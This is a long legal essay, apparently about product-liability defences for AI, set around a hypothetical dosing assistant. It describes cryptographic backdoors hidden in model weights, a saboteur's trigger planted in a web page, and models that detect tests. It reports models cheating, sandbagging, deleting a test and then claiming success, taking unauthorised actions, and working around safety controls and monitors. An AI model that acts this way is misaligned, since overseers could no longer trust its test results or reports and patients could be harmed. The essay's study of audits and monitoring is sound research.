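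A backdoor of this kind can be planted in any classifier, assuming only that one-way functions (easy to compute but infeasible to reverse) exist. Further training may not remove it, because Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network, with one extra layer, so that gradient descent (the standard way of adjusting weights) leaves it unchanged.

An auditor who can read the weights has a much better chance of detecting the backdoor. The construction does not hide the checker, which *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes as easy to discover by inspection. The auditor still could not produce a trigger, but would have good reason to reject the model.

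A tester with a list of discontinued medicines might find the name that triggers the cough-syrup rule, but only the key holder can make a cryptographic trigger. An innocent user would almost never type one by chance, but could still set one off if the saboteur hid a signed string in a web page about painkillers. When the user asks the dosing assistant to read the page and suggest a dose, it recommends ten times the safe amount.

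### Weights that only look random

The white-box result concerns a simple type of network that uses random Fourier features. Training draws the first layer of weights at random, leaves them alone, and learns only how much each resulting feature should count. The classifier is

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

where x is the input, gᵢ and bᵢ are random, and wᵢ are the learned values.

The planter draws the gᵢ from a doctored distribution. The points look like a round, random cloud, but along one secret direction they lie in thin, evenly spaced layers. The backdoor key encodes that direction, and adding the key to an input shifts every gᵢ·x by about half a unit. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, this shift changes the sign of every term in the sum and turns a refusal into an approval.

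Distinguishing the doctored weights from ordinary ones requires solving the Continuous Learning With Errors problem, which is provably as hard as finding fairly short vectors in arbitrary lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for random ReLU networks, another one-layer design. This construction relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern confined to a few coordinates of noisy data.

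In both constructions the planter tampers only with the random numbers, so the bank could receive a backdoored model even if it chose the training data, dictated the algorithm and verified that the firm followed it.

The proof does not apply to commercial language models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the proof requires a single-layer network whose weights come from a known random distribution, whereas a pre-trained model has fixed weights that follow no known formula.

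### Extensions to language models

Researchers have tried to close this gap with indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2024 construction that uses this technique to plant white-box backdoors in a class of neural networks and language models. The construction converts the network into a circuit of logic gates, embeds the backdoor and converts the result back into a network. Obfuscation is still impractical, according to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*. A network produced this way would probably also look strange enough for a careful buyer to refuse it.

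Another method builds cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the usual design for language models. No efficient attacker can make such a model misbehave without the key, even by studying the weights. But *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* notes that this falls short of full white-box undetectability, so an auditor with access to the weights might still recognise that the model contains a backdoor.

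| Construction | Models covered | Auditor who only asks questions | Auditor who reads the weights | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | any classifier | finds nothing | sees the checker, cannot make a trigger | one-way functions |
| Random Fourier features | one hidden layer, random weights | finds nothing | finds nothing | hard problems on arbitrary lattices |
| Random ReLU network | one hidden layer, random weights | finds nothing | finds nothing | hardness of sparse PCA |
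| Obfuscation | some neural networks and language models | finds nothing | finds nothing | secure obfuscation, still impractical |

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* studies a stronger guarantee, under which even unlimited computing power would not reveal the backdoor, so a faster algorithm would not reveal it either.

### The assumptions after autumn 2026

These assumptions still appear to hold, which a court would want to know because AI systems overturned several beliefs about hard problems in the autumn of 2026.

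One-way functions cannot exist if P equals NP, meaning roughly that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow still treats P versus NP as an open question and believes the two are different (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity, 2026).

In October, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time. According to Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the new algorithm's running time is 2 raised to roughly n log log n/√log n, where n is the number of variables. That is less than exponential but far more than polynomial time, which is bounded by a fixed power of n. The definition of undetectability requires only that no polynomial-time test can find the backdoor, so the refutation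 does not affect it.

The lattice results came closer to affecting the Fourier construction. On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattices, which have extra algebraic regularity. Aaronson concluded in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) that two structured problems no longer count as hard for quantum computers, but that the generic versions apparently still do. The Fourier construction uses arbitrary lattices, which need not have this structure. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), Anthropic found no better attack on mainstream systems built on unstructured lattices, and some of its other findings strengthen the theory behind them. Shafi Goldwasser, the first author of the backdoor paper, also writes that the research does not weaken these systems (*In the age of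 AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026).

Smart (2026), in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, used ChatGPT to derive attacks from the October refutation, some of which extend to general lattice problems. The attacks depend on further hypotheses, are far too slow to use, and would at most force someone planting a backdoor to choose larger parameters. The theoretical computer science section of *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists no result on sparse PCA, but this is weak evidence that the problem is still hard, since the list dates from early October.

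On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not identify the affected schemes, but said that the American post-quantum standards were not among them. Someone planting a new backdoor could use a signature scheme that has not been broken. A backdoor that already relied on a broken scheme would lose its protection only against people who knew how to exploit the weakness. The two companies are withholding their methods, so another developer could probably argue that this knowledge was inaccessible to it, but Anthropic and OpenAI could hardly make that argument about their own models.

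Nobody has proved these assumptions, but that matters less in court than in mathematics, because the defence concerns the state of knowledge. The company has to show that no accessible method could solve the problem at the relevant date, not that no such method can ever exist. On the control-period reading, a solution found in 2029 would therefore matter only to a company that still controlled its model then.

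### A danger known from a proof

On the German and English reading, the company loses the defence if people already knew of this kind of danger. Goldwasser and colleagues gave a clear warning in April 2022, when they wrote that anyone using a classifier from an untrusted trainer must assume the risk of a backdoor. A company that relies on their proof that nobody can find an individual backdoor also largely concedes that such backdoors are possible, because the same proof shows both.

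The company could argue that a theorem about one-layer classifiers gave it no evidence about language models. That argument was fair in 2022 but much weaker after the obfuscation work covered language models in 2024. The company could also argue that a theorem shows only that sabotage is possible, not that anyone has done it. But a proof is better evidence than the single isolated opinion that would have satisfied Advocate General Tesauro. After the sleeper-agent experiments, a court would probably treat a cryptographic backdoor as a better-hidden form of a known danger.

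If a court followed *Scholten* and asked whether anyone could have found this particular backdoor, the answer would depend on how the backdoor was built. If it used a signature checker, the company would probably lose, because someone reading the weights could have found the backdoor. The same applies to a small firm that rents the model over the internet and never sees the weights, since the European test ignores the producer's own circumstances.

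With a white-box undetectable backdoor, the company should win. A court would need to apply Mr Justice Burton's 50% threshold with care, because any test that flagged more than half of the backdoored models would also flag more than half of the clean ones. The company could meet the threshold only by discarding most of its good models, and such a test would not discover the defect in any useful sense.

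The company would still have to prove that the backdoor was of this type. Scans that found nothing are not enough, because they can miss an ordinary backdoor too. The attack itself might provide better evidence. In the Fourier construction, subtracting the original input from a triggered one reveals the key, and an expert could then show the hidden layers in the weights. Without a saved input or a confession, the company may be unable to prove what kind of backdoor the model had.

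Whoever planted the backdoor could always detect it, but that knowledge should not count against an innocent company. If a rival's unpublished research is inaccessible, a saboteur's key must be too. It is also doubtful that the password to one model is "scientific and technical knowledge". A supplier whose managers ordered the backdoor does not deserve this protection. A rogue engineer is a harder case, because a court would have to decide whether an employee's secret counts as the employer's knowledge, which Article 11 does not address.

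### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding random noise to each input and averaging the model's answers. If the trigger is a very small change to the input, the noise stops it from working. But the company must know roughly how large the change could be, and someone planting a backdoor who knows how much noise to expect can design a trigger that still works. Enough noise to stop every trigger might make the model useless.

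*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) starts from an older method for correcting a faulty program without finding out which inputs it gets wrong. Suppose a program adds numbers but gets 15% of sums wrong, scattered at random. To compute 20 + 7, a user can pick a random number such as 5, run the program on 20 + 5 and 7 − 5, and then use it to add the two results. All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³), so repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result almost always gives 27.

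The paper discusses whether a similar method could remove backdoors from machine learning models. The method suits arithmetic because one can rebuild the answer to a question from the answers to random questions, but there is no obvious way to do this with a question about painkillers.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) establishes a more general limit. When an attacker's method must work for a randomly chosen trigger, efficient defence is impossible for classes of model rich enough to support obfuscation. Large language models may well be that rich, and if so, no efficient cleaning method will work on all of them.

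If a method did work on the dosing assistant, it would not discover the defect, but the user could cite Burton J's ruling that eliminating a defect counts as discovering it. However, the surrogate tests in that case identified particular bags to discard, whereas noise is applied to every input without identifying any of them as a problem. If every available precaution counted as discovery, the defence would become a negligence test. The better view is probably that cleaning alone does not defeat the European defence.

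This difficulty does not arise in American design law. Under section 2(b) of the Restatement, the user can propose the cleaning method as a reasonable alternative design, whether or not it detects anything. The company would object to its cost and the loss of accuracy. For the dosing assistant, the dose filter is still the better proposal, because cryptography in the weights cannot hide an overdose in the output. The user needs no alternative design if the court treats the saboteur's change as a manufacturing defect.

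### Who pays for the saboteur's work

Suppose the dosing company built its assistant on a supplier's model, and an employee of the supplier planted the backdoor. Under Article 8 of the European Union's new Directive, the user can sue the dosing company as manufacturer of the whole product, including any defective component it chose to integrate. The user can also sue the supplier as manufacturer of the defective component. If the supplier is outside the EU, its importer or authorised representative may be liable too.

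Article 12 lets the court hold both companies liable for the full amount. If the damages are €200,000, the user can collect the whole sum from whichever company has the money. That company can then use Article 14 to seek a contribution from the other. The dosing company cannot rely on a disclaimer against the user, because Article 15 forbids contract terms that limit liability to the injured person.

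Both companies might argue that the saboteur caused the injury by planting the backdoor and then putting the trigger on a web page. Under Article 13, this does not reduce what they owe if the product's defect also contributed. The user's fault can reduce it, for instance if the user ignored a clear maximum dose on the packet. The companies can sue the saboteur under ordinary national law, but this is of little use if nobody can identify the saboteur or the saboteur has no money.

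Under Article 12(2), the dosing company loses its right to a contribution from the supplier if the supplier was a small or micro enterprise when it released its software and the contract waived the claim. A difference in dates could have the same effect. Suppose the supplier sold the weights in January 2027 with no means of updating them, somebody published a working detector in June, and the hosted assistant injured the user in September. Under the Amsterdam and control-period readings together, the supplier could be excused while the dosing company remained liable. The dosing company would then pay all the compensation, because Article 14 allows claims only against operators who are themselves liable.

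A firm that builds on free downloaded weights is even more exposed. If the open-source exemption protects the hobbyist who released them, the firm alone must compensate the user. It has no claim against the hobbyist under Article 14, and the licence for the weights may well exclude other claims.

Under Article 8(2), someone who fine-tunes another company's weights and republishes them counts as a manufacturer if the change is a substantial modification made outside the original maker's control. Article 11(1)(g) gives them another defence if they can prove that the defect relates to a part the modification did not affect. This is hard to prove because fine-tuning usually changes weights throughout a model. A signature checker built to survive gradient descent would be an exception, since the modifier could compare the two sets of weights and show that the checker had not changed. But the same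 comparison would show a court where the checker was, which would undermine any claim that nobody could have found it.

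## Models that behave differently when they are tested

The company behind the dosing assistant is in a stronger position if nobody planted the harmful behaviour. Suppose the assistant has no cough-syrup rule, but it gives safe doses when it seems to be under test and sometimes recommends ten times the safe dose when a real patient seems to be asking. Training could produce such a model by accident. A scanner that looks for a memorised trigger would miss this behaviour, because the model has not memorised one.

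A model that behaves differently when it is tested needs evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) treats this as a capability, separate from the tendency to act on it. A model that recognises a test may behave well because it is being watched, or badly because its actions in the test have no real consequences.

### How well models recognise a test

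According to Li and colleagues, the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use was made in 2025 by Joe Needham and colleagues. They collected 1,000 transcripts of tests and real use from 61 sources and asked nine leading models to classify them. The best AUROC was 0.83 across all transcripts and 0.95 on those of agents, which are models that work through a task with software tools. An AUROC of 0.95 means that, given one agent test and one real agent session, the model would pick out the test about 95 times in 100.

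Li and colleagues ran a similar study in 2026 with 12 models and 746 mostly newer transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three companies that keep their weights private scored highest in its family. The study also found two weaknesses in the earlier method. Needham's team had chosen its five questions because they worked well on GPT-4.1, but those questions worked less well on some other models. About 11% of the variation in scores came from which model had written the real conversation, a factor unrelated to whether a conversation was a test.

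Both studies asked the models outright, so Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. Remarks about being tested in a model's written reasoning give a lower limit, because a model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic reported that such remarks rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

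### Suppressing the sense of being tested

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained models not to act covertly. A drop in covert actions during tests could mean that the training had worked or that the models had become better at noticing tests. Apollo's Hobbhahn (2025) reported in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that models searched for files with names like "grader.py" and reasoned about what the grader wanted. Covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed the models' awareness of being tested and decreased when they added it. At least some of the good conduct therefore depended on the models recognising the test.

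Anthropic tried a more direct method on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its researchers looked for features that had become stronger during alignment training. A feature is a pattern in the model's activations that corresponds to a recognisable idea. Several of the features they found concerned fake or suspicious content, and the researchers weakened these while the model worked, a technique called steering. According to Hobbhahn, the model then mentioned being in a test much less often and misbehaved more. Li and colleagues cite similar findings from other teams and from Anthropic's later work on Claude Opus 4.7.

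These experiments are good evidence that recognising a test can cause a model to behave better. They are less useful for estimating how often it misbehaves with real users, because weakening a pattern for "this looks fake" might also make the model less suspicious in general. A claimant's expert should therefore not present the rate of misbehaviour measured under steering as the rate in ordinary use.

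Models can also behave worse in tests than in real work. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was meant to measure did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions.

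*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a blog post, describes a small experiment that found the more worrying pattern in a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The task gave the model an obvious opportunity to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely changed Fable 5.1's cheating rate, which went from 57% to 53%. The author calls the result very tentative because the work took a couple of days and the comparison covers one task.

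A court therefore can't assume that a model which recognises tests is more dangerous in use. The court needs evidence about the model in question, and preferably about the behaviour that caused the injury.

### Three thousand safe answers

Suppose the company asks its assistant 3,000 dosing questions before release and gets 3,000 safe answers. If the test questions are representative of real use, the company can be 95% confident that the true overdose rate is below about 1 in 1,000.

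Now suppose the assistant recognises 95% of the tests and always behaves well in those. This figure is invented, and an AUROC of 0.95 does not mean the same thing. If the assistant gives an overdose to 1 real patient in 100, and does the same in the 150 tests it doesn't recognise, the company should expect only 1.5 overdoses in its 3,000 tests and has about a 22% chance of seeing none. Without evaluation awareness, it would have expected 30 and almost certainly have seen at least one. Running more tests of the same kind raises the chance of seeing an overdose only slowly, and not at all if the assistant recognises every test.

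The test record is therefore weak evidence that the assistant was safe. To use the defence, the company would also have to show that other methods, including steering and the interpretability tools that look for hidden goals, would have failed to reveal the defect.

### What developers have published

A system card is a developer's description of a model and its test results. In October 2025 Anthropic left out of its card for Claude Haiku 4.5 the full results of a group of tests that included chances to commit blackmail and attempt murder. According to the passage quoted by Willison (2025), the model had remarked so often that it was in a test that the company did not trust the results to represent real behaviour. In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic wrote that the model's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, though the effects on behaviour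 had so far been modest.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, warns that the company's assessments "may be fooled by a sufficiently clever model" trying to hide its intentions. Researchers had used a tool that translates the model's activations into ordinary sentences, mostly on transcripts already flagged as concerning. In one simulated conversation spread over many months, an early version of the model gave sensible support to a dependent user. Nobody had mentioned graders, but the tool's output repeatedly referred to a graded exercise. In other cases the model apparently thought the situation was a fake test and took an unauthorised action anyway. Anthropic also acknowledged that external evaluators, not its own tests, had caught some recent incidents.

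By November, Anthropic's reviewers had found that awareness of a test shaped a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (Cheema, 2026). Cheema complains that the card gives almost no indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, which matters more to a court than how often it occurred.

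One test measured how often a model went beyond the target it had permission to work on when its task was difficult or impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a rate of 0% for the new model, against 48% for its predecessor without production safeguards. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company added that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings" and that readers should consider it alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

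The 2026 International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives the same warning for the whole field. Its press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (AAP), describes models that can distinguish tests from deployment and change their behaviour accordingly. The report concludes that dangerous capabilities "could go undetected before deployment" (quoted in barnoldlaw, 2026).

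### Whether the tendency is a defect before anyone is hurt

Behaving differently in a test is not by itself a defect. A model that takes more care with patients than with testers is safer in use than in tests. To prove a defect, the user would have to show that the assistant tends to give overdoses in actual use.

An AI assistant's tendency to mislead patients about doses can be a defect before anybody takes an overdose. In *Boston Scientific*, the EU Court of Justice treated the pacemakers' abnormal risk of failure as the defect, even though a given device might never have failed. By the same reasoning, an assistant that misleads 1 patient in 100 could be defective from its first day, although a patient who can check the dose on the packet depends on it less than a heart patient depends on a pacemaker.

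The pacemakers were abnormal compared with other pacemakers, so a claimant should not rely only on the difference between the assistant's behaviour in tests and in use. The overdoses are unacceptable even if, as the company might reply, every leading model has some evaluation awareness, because patients are entitled to expect the assistant to be as safe in use as it was in tests.

However, people can claim for a defect only if it causes damage. In the pacemaker case, the damage was the cost of replacement surgery, whereas someone who reads about the assistant's tendency and deletes the app has lost almost nothing.

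Treating the model's tendency as the defect makes the defence harder to prove. The company has to show that nobody could have discovered the tendency, not just that nobody could have predicted the one answer that caused the injury. An overdose recommended to any earlier patient might have revealed the tendency.

### A published warning as evidence of knowledge

On the German and English reading, the company loses the defence if accessible knowledge already included this kind of danger. System cards are accessible because they are free to read and developers write them partly for companies that build on their models. They also count against the developers' competitors, and against a small firm that rented its model and never opened the card.

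The company's best reply is that a general warning that tests can mislead does not reveal the specific failure a test has missed. Doctors in the blood case knew that transfusions caused hepatitis, as well as that their tests were imperfect. The company could also use *Feldman* to argue that if a warning of an unknowable danger gives a patient no information, it can hardly prove that the developer had any.

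This is a fair answer to standard legal wording repeated in every card, but it is much weaker against measured results and particular examples. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic describes an early version that told a user how its program had performed "in my runs" when it had not run the program. If the dosing assistant told a patient that it had checked the dose against an official table when it had not, a developer could hardly call that an unknown kind of danger after September 2026.

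| What was already public | What later hurt the patient | The defence on the German and English reading |
|---|---|---|
| only a general warning that tests may understate misbehaviour | a kind of behaviour that nobody had reported | arguable |
| the same warning, and reports of models giving dangerous medical advice | an overdose recommended in use but not in tests | probably fails |
| an example of a model claiming to have done work it had not done | an overdose after the assistant falsely claimed to have checked the dose | almost certainly fails |

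The middle row is the most likely case. The company might argue that nobody had connected the two pieces of knowledge, since Howells would treat a risk as undiscovered until someone does. But the International AI Safety Report makes much the same connection when it warns that tests could miss dangerous capabilities. That is probably enough, even though the report does not mention painkillers.

In the United States, the same documents would help a claimant show that the risk was foreseeable. Warnings from two leading developers and an international scientific report probably satisfy even California's stricter wording.

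Developers may also object that companies will write their cards less frankly if the cards can be used against them in court. The objection has some force. A company whose card is quoted against it will ask its lawyers to write the next one, and the other firms and researchers who rely on the cards will learn less.

A developer would gain little under the European test by hiding its results, though, because by late 2026 other companies' publications were enough to make the danger known. A court could also order the developer to disclose the results, and having hidden them would make it look far worse in a claim based on fault.

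The stronger worry is that companies will stop measuring evaluation awareness so that they have no results to publish or disclose. This could help them under the Amsterdam reading, but not under the German and English one, because the danger is already known. Courts could encourage candour by counting a frank card in the developer's favour where its care matters, such as in a negligence claim or when a jury sets punitive damages. They could still treat the card as evidence of what people knew.

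### Whether monitoring counts as discovery

A court that followed *Scholten* would ask whether anyone could have found the tendency in this assistant. Testing before release may have been unable to reveal it. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* points out that even indirect measures of evaluation awareness, such as probes, need data from real deployment to show that they work. The company has that data once patients are using the assistant.

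Monitoring means reviewing what a model does in real use, usually with another model as the reviewer. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2% contained a severe case of evading monitoring, and about 2% a severe case of misrepresenting success. In one session, an agent deleted a test it could not convert, then said it had converted the set. Monitoring can also find much rarer behaviour, as when Anthropic caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of the internal responses it monitored.

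The Directive's phrase "scientific and technical knowledge" seems to cover a published method of reviewing conversations, though the company might argue that it refers only to what science knows and not to what a company finds by watching its customers. The company would be applying the method to conversations as the blood service would have applied a test to a donation. The court in *Feldman* similarly thought that a maker could learn of a danger from doctors' and patients' complaints. Monitoring should therefore count on the control-period reading while the company still runs the assistant.

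Reviewing the assistant's answers after release counts as a way to discover the defect only if it could have revealed the tendency before the injury. Suppose patients ask a million dosing questions a month and the assistant gives an overdose in 1 of every 10,000 answers, which is 100 overdoses a month. A reviewer who checked a random 1% of the answers would have about a 63% chance of seeing at least one overdose in the first month. A reviewer who checked every answer but missed half the overdoses would still find about 50. For a dosing app, the reviewer could be the same conventional program that the user would propose as a filter. But if the assistant injured the user on its first morning in use, there might have been no earlier overdoses to find.

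The company could object that health conversations are private. Privacy may limit who can read them, but automated review of conversations with the names removed is less intrusive, and a company should not gain a defence by choosing to keep no logs. The company could also argue that the model would have hidden its behaviour from the monitor. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was unusually good at completing covert tasks undetected, and took this as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor. That finding matters for an agent that has many steps in which to hide something, but an overdose in a health answer would be visible in the text being monitored.

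OpenAI has developed a way to get some of the benefit of observing real use before a model is released. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes replaying the openings of recent real conversations, with identifying details removed, through the new model. The questions came from real users, so they should contain fewer signs of a test. OpenAI published the method in June 2026, so a company that released an assistant in January 2027 and relied on the undiscoverable-defect defence would have to explain why the method would not have revealed the defect.

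A start-up's one good explanation would be that it has no past conversations to replay. It cannot access large developers' conversations, just as it cannot access their unpublished research. Public collections exist, and OpenAI tested one by having five of its models answer roughly 100,000 old conversations and comparing the failures with its estimates for current use. OpenAI cautioned that older conversations may not bring out the same failures, because people now use AI differently. The start-up could run a supervised trial with a few hundred patients, but this would probably miss an overdose that occurs once in 10,000 answers.

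This excuse becomes weaker for a hosted assistant as the company accumulates its own record of conversations, but not for a model that runs on the patient's laptop with no updates and no connection to the company. The company never sees how that model behaves with patients, and only knowledge at the release date counts. If nobody had reported that kind of behaviour either, the company could plausibly use the defence even in Germany or England, provided that the court treated the behaviour as a design defect.

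## Hidden-objective audits: how better tools move the legal threshold

A model that misbehaves only in real use may be pursuing an objective its developer never intended. Suppose the dosing company trained its assistant on scores from a second model, which predicted how patients would rate each answer. Patients like quick relief, so the scores slightly favoured higher doses. The assistant could have learned to maximise its scores at the expense of safe doses, and there would be no trigger phrase for a scanner to find.

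An alignment audit is a search for hidden objectives in an AI model. To learn how often audits succeed, researchers train a model to have a hidden objective and ask people or AI agents who don't know the objective to find it.

### Four teams and one model

The best-known exercise of this kind is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), which came largely from Anthropic. The hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, the scoring models that developers use in training. The researchers first trained a language model on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as rating recipes higher if they include chocolate, and then trained it to exploit all but five of them. The model also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just a list of habits. Further training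 taught it not to admit the aim when asked.

Four teams had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data succeeded, the fastest in about 90 minutes. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, failed. The successful teams searched the training data, tricked the model into revealing information, and used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into features.

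The result is encouraging, but the invented documents made the search easier, because a team that found one had more or less found the answer. Nobody had noticed that the dosing company's scoring model favoured high doses, so the company's training data would contain no document explaining it.

### Audits by AI agents

Later in 2025, Bricken, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic had AI agents audit the same model. A single agent found the hidden objective in about 13% of attempts. When another agent pooled the findings of many parallel investigations, the rate rose to 42%.

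Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*, because a single model is a poor basis for a general success rate. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as giving in to users who are wrong or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted the behaviours with either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, then investigated each model and submitted ten guesses, succeeding if any was right.

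| Agent's tools | Models | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary chat only | all 56 | 35.5% |
| chat and the best extra tool | all 56 | 58.0% |
| chat and the best extra tool | the type easiest to audit | 86.6% |
| average across tools | the type hardest to audit | 22.2% |
| chat and a tool that steers the model towards honesty | all 56 | 22.3% |

In the best tool, a helper model writes many opening passages and the audited model continues them as plain text, outside its usual role as an assistant. Tools that read the model's internal computations did worse on average. The honesty tool was harmful because steered models often produced false confessions of faults, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

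These rates would matter to a court that followed the Dutch *Scholten* ruling. Under Mr Justice Burton's 50% threshold, the company would keep the defence if chat were the only method available, but lose it once the best tool was public. If the assistant resembled the hardest models, the company would probably keep the defence even with that tool public.

A company can also run an agent more than once. In one setting, the chat-only agent found a model's bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 attempts. At that rate, eleven attempts would have about a 51% chance of finding it at least once (1 − (15/16)¹¹). The agent writes about 25,000 tokens per attempt, so the computing cost is small. The company could feasibly check the resulting guesses, of which there would be up to 110. There is no obvious reason to limit the European test to one attempt.

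### Where audits fail

AuditBench contains no harmless models, so its success rates do not measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a harmless one. The UK AI Security Institute's exercise, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), did include harmless models. One team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, meaning they deliberately did worse on a test than they could. Another team spent 160 person-hours trying to identify the sandbaggers without retraining any model. It classified only one model correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three harmless models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly.

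Probes correctly indicated deception in one sandbagging model on many tasks, and Taylor and colleagues found them more effective than reading the models' answers. But harmless quirks that the first team had planted also triggered the probes, and the auditors struggled to tell which readings to trust.

This evidence gives a company limited help in pleading the defence. The people who prepared the models were trying to fool the auditors, whereas the dosing assistant learned its objective by accident and might be easier to detect. Taylor and colleagues also warn that ten models and one team of auditors are too small a sample to estimate a detection rate.

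Defence lawyers will probably also cite *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025). Neel Nanda works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, so the title is a concession from inside the field. He doubts that current lines of research will produce highly reliable ways to check whether superintelligent systems are safe. But he still values interpretability as one layer of protection among several, and he adds that methods based on a model's outputs are not highly reliable either. He also told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which are a simpler interpretability tool.

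Nanda's standard is much higher than a court's. A method that finds six in ten hidden objectives can't guarantee protection against a dangerous superintelligence, but it is good enough to defeat the defence under the 50% threshold. His argument is also about future systems, not a dosing app sold in 2027.

Laboratories have since changed what they expect from interpretability. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Nanda wrote with Lewis Smith and other colleagues in December 2025, describes the Google DeepMind team's move away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar change at Anthropic, from a long-term effort to understand models fully to work that could improve safety within about 18 months.

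Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He worries that reading a model's answers and written reasoning will therefore catch fewer problems. This matters for the defence because a published audit method can become less effective on new models, so it might miss a defect in a 2027 model that it could have found in a 2025 one.

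### From a finding to legal knowledge

A detection method usually starts as one team's result. Other researchers repeat it, someone turns it into a tool that outsiders can run, and eventually companies use it routinely. Legal tests differ on which of these stages a method must reach before it counts against a maker.

| Stage | Example for hidden objectives | Tests that would probably count it |
|---|---|---|
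| One-off result | the four-team exercise, March 2025 | the European test, if others could repeat the method from the publication |
| Replicated method | AI agents auditing the same model, July 2025 | also California's "generally recognized" test, if the replication is convincing |
| Tool that others can run | Petri, an open-source auditing agent, October 2025; AuditBench's agent, February 2026 | also Missouri's test of what anyone could "reasonably" discover, and Massachusetts' test of reasonable testing |
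| Routine practice | audits before release at a few large developers | also a negligence test that relies on industry custom |

The American entries in the table are estimates. The July 2025 replication is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic's researchers again did the work and used the same model.

The table covers methods for finding the defect in a particular model, but on the German and English reading, knowledge of the kind of danger is enough to defeat the defence. By March 2025, researchers had demonstrated a model with a concealed objective. They had planted the objective themselves, so the company could still say that nobody had seen one arise by accident, but that argument is weak after the developers' own warnings about situational misbehaviour.

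The European test takes effect earlier than industry custom because it depends on what people know rather than on what companies do. Custom changes slowly because companies have to hire auditors and delay releases, and none wants to be the first to pay for this. The European test can change when a university publishes an audit, even if the entire industry puts off its own audits for years.

Suppose the dosing company had sold its assistant in June 2025 as a file it could not update. A European claimant could rely on the four-team exercise, then three months old. Under Missouri's rule, the company could reply that no outsider yet had a ready-made tool. If it followed the custom of other app makers, it might have a good defence to a negligence claim even today.

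The first finding is not conclusive, because the European company can still prove that the method would have missed its own defect. It would cite the sandbagging exercise as evidence that a method that succeeds in one contest may fail in another.

### Untried tools, false alarms and privileged access

Most auditing tools have a track record only on fairly small models. AuditBench's main results come from one model with 70 billion parameters, and the sandbagging models in the final contest were built from that same model. A developer with a much larger model may argue that nobody knew whether the tools would work on it.

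In Europe this uncertainty should count against the developer, which bears the burden of proof. If the developer has kept the weights, it can run the old auditing agent on them now. It must use the agent as it was at release, including the AI model inside it, because a 2028 agent could find things that a 2026 agent would have missed. This could be hard if the agent's supplier has withdrawn the older model.

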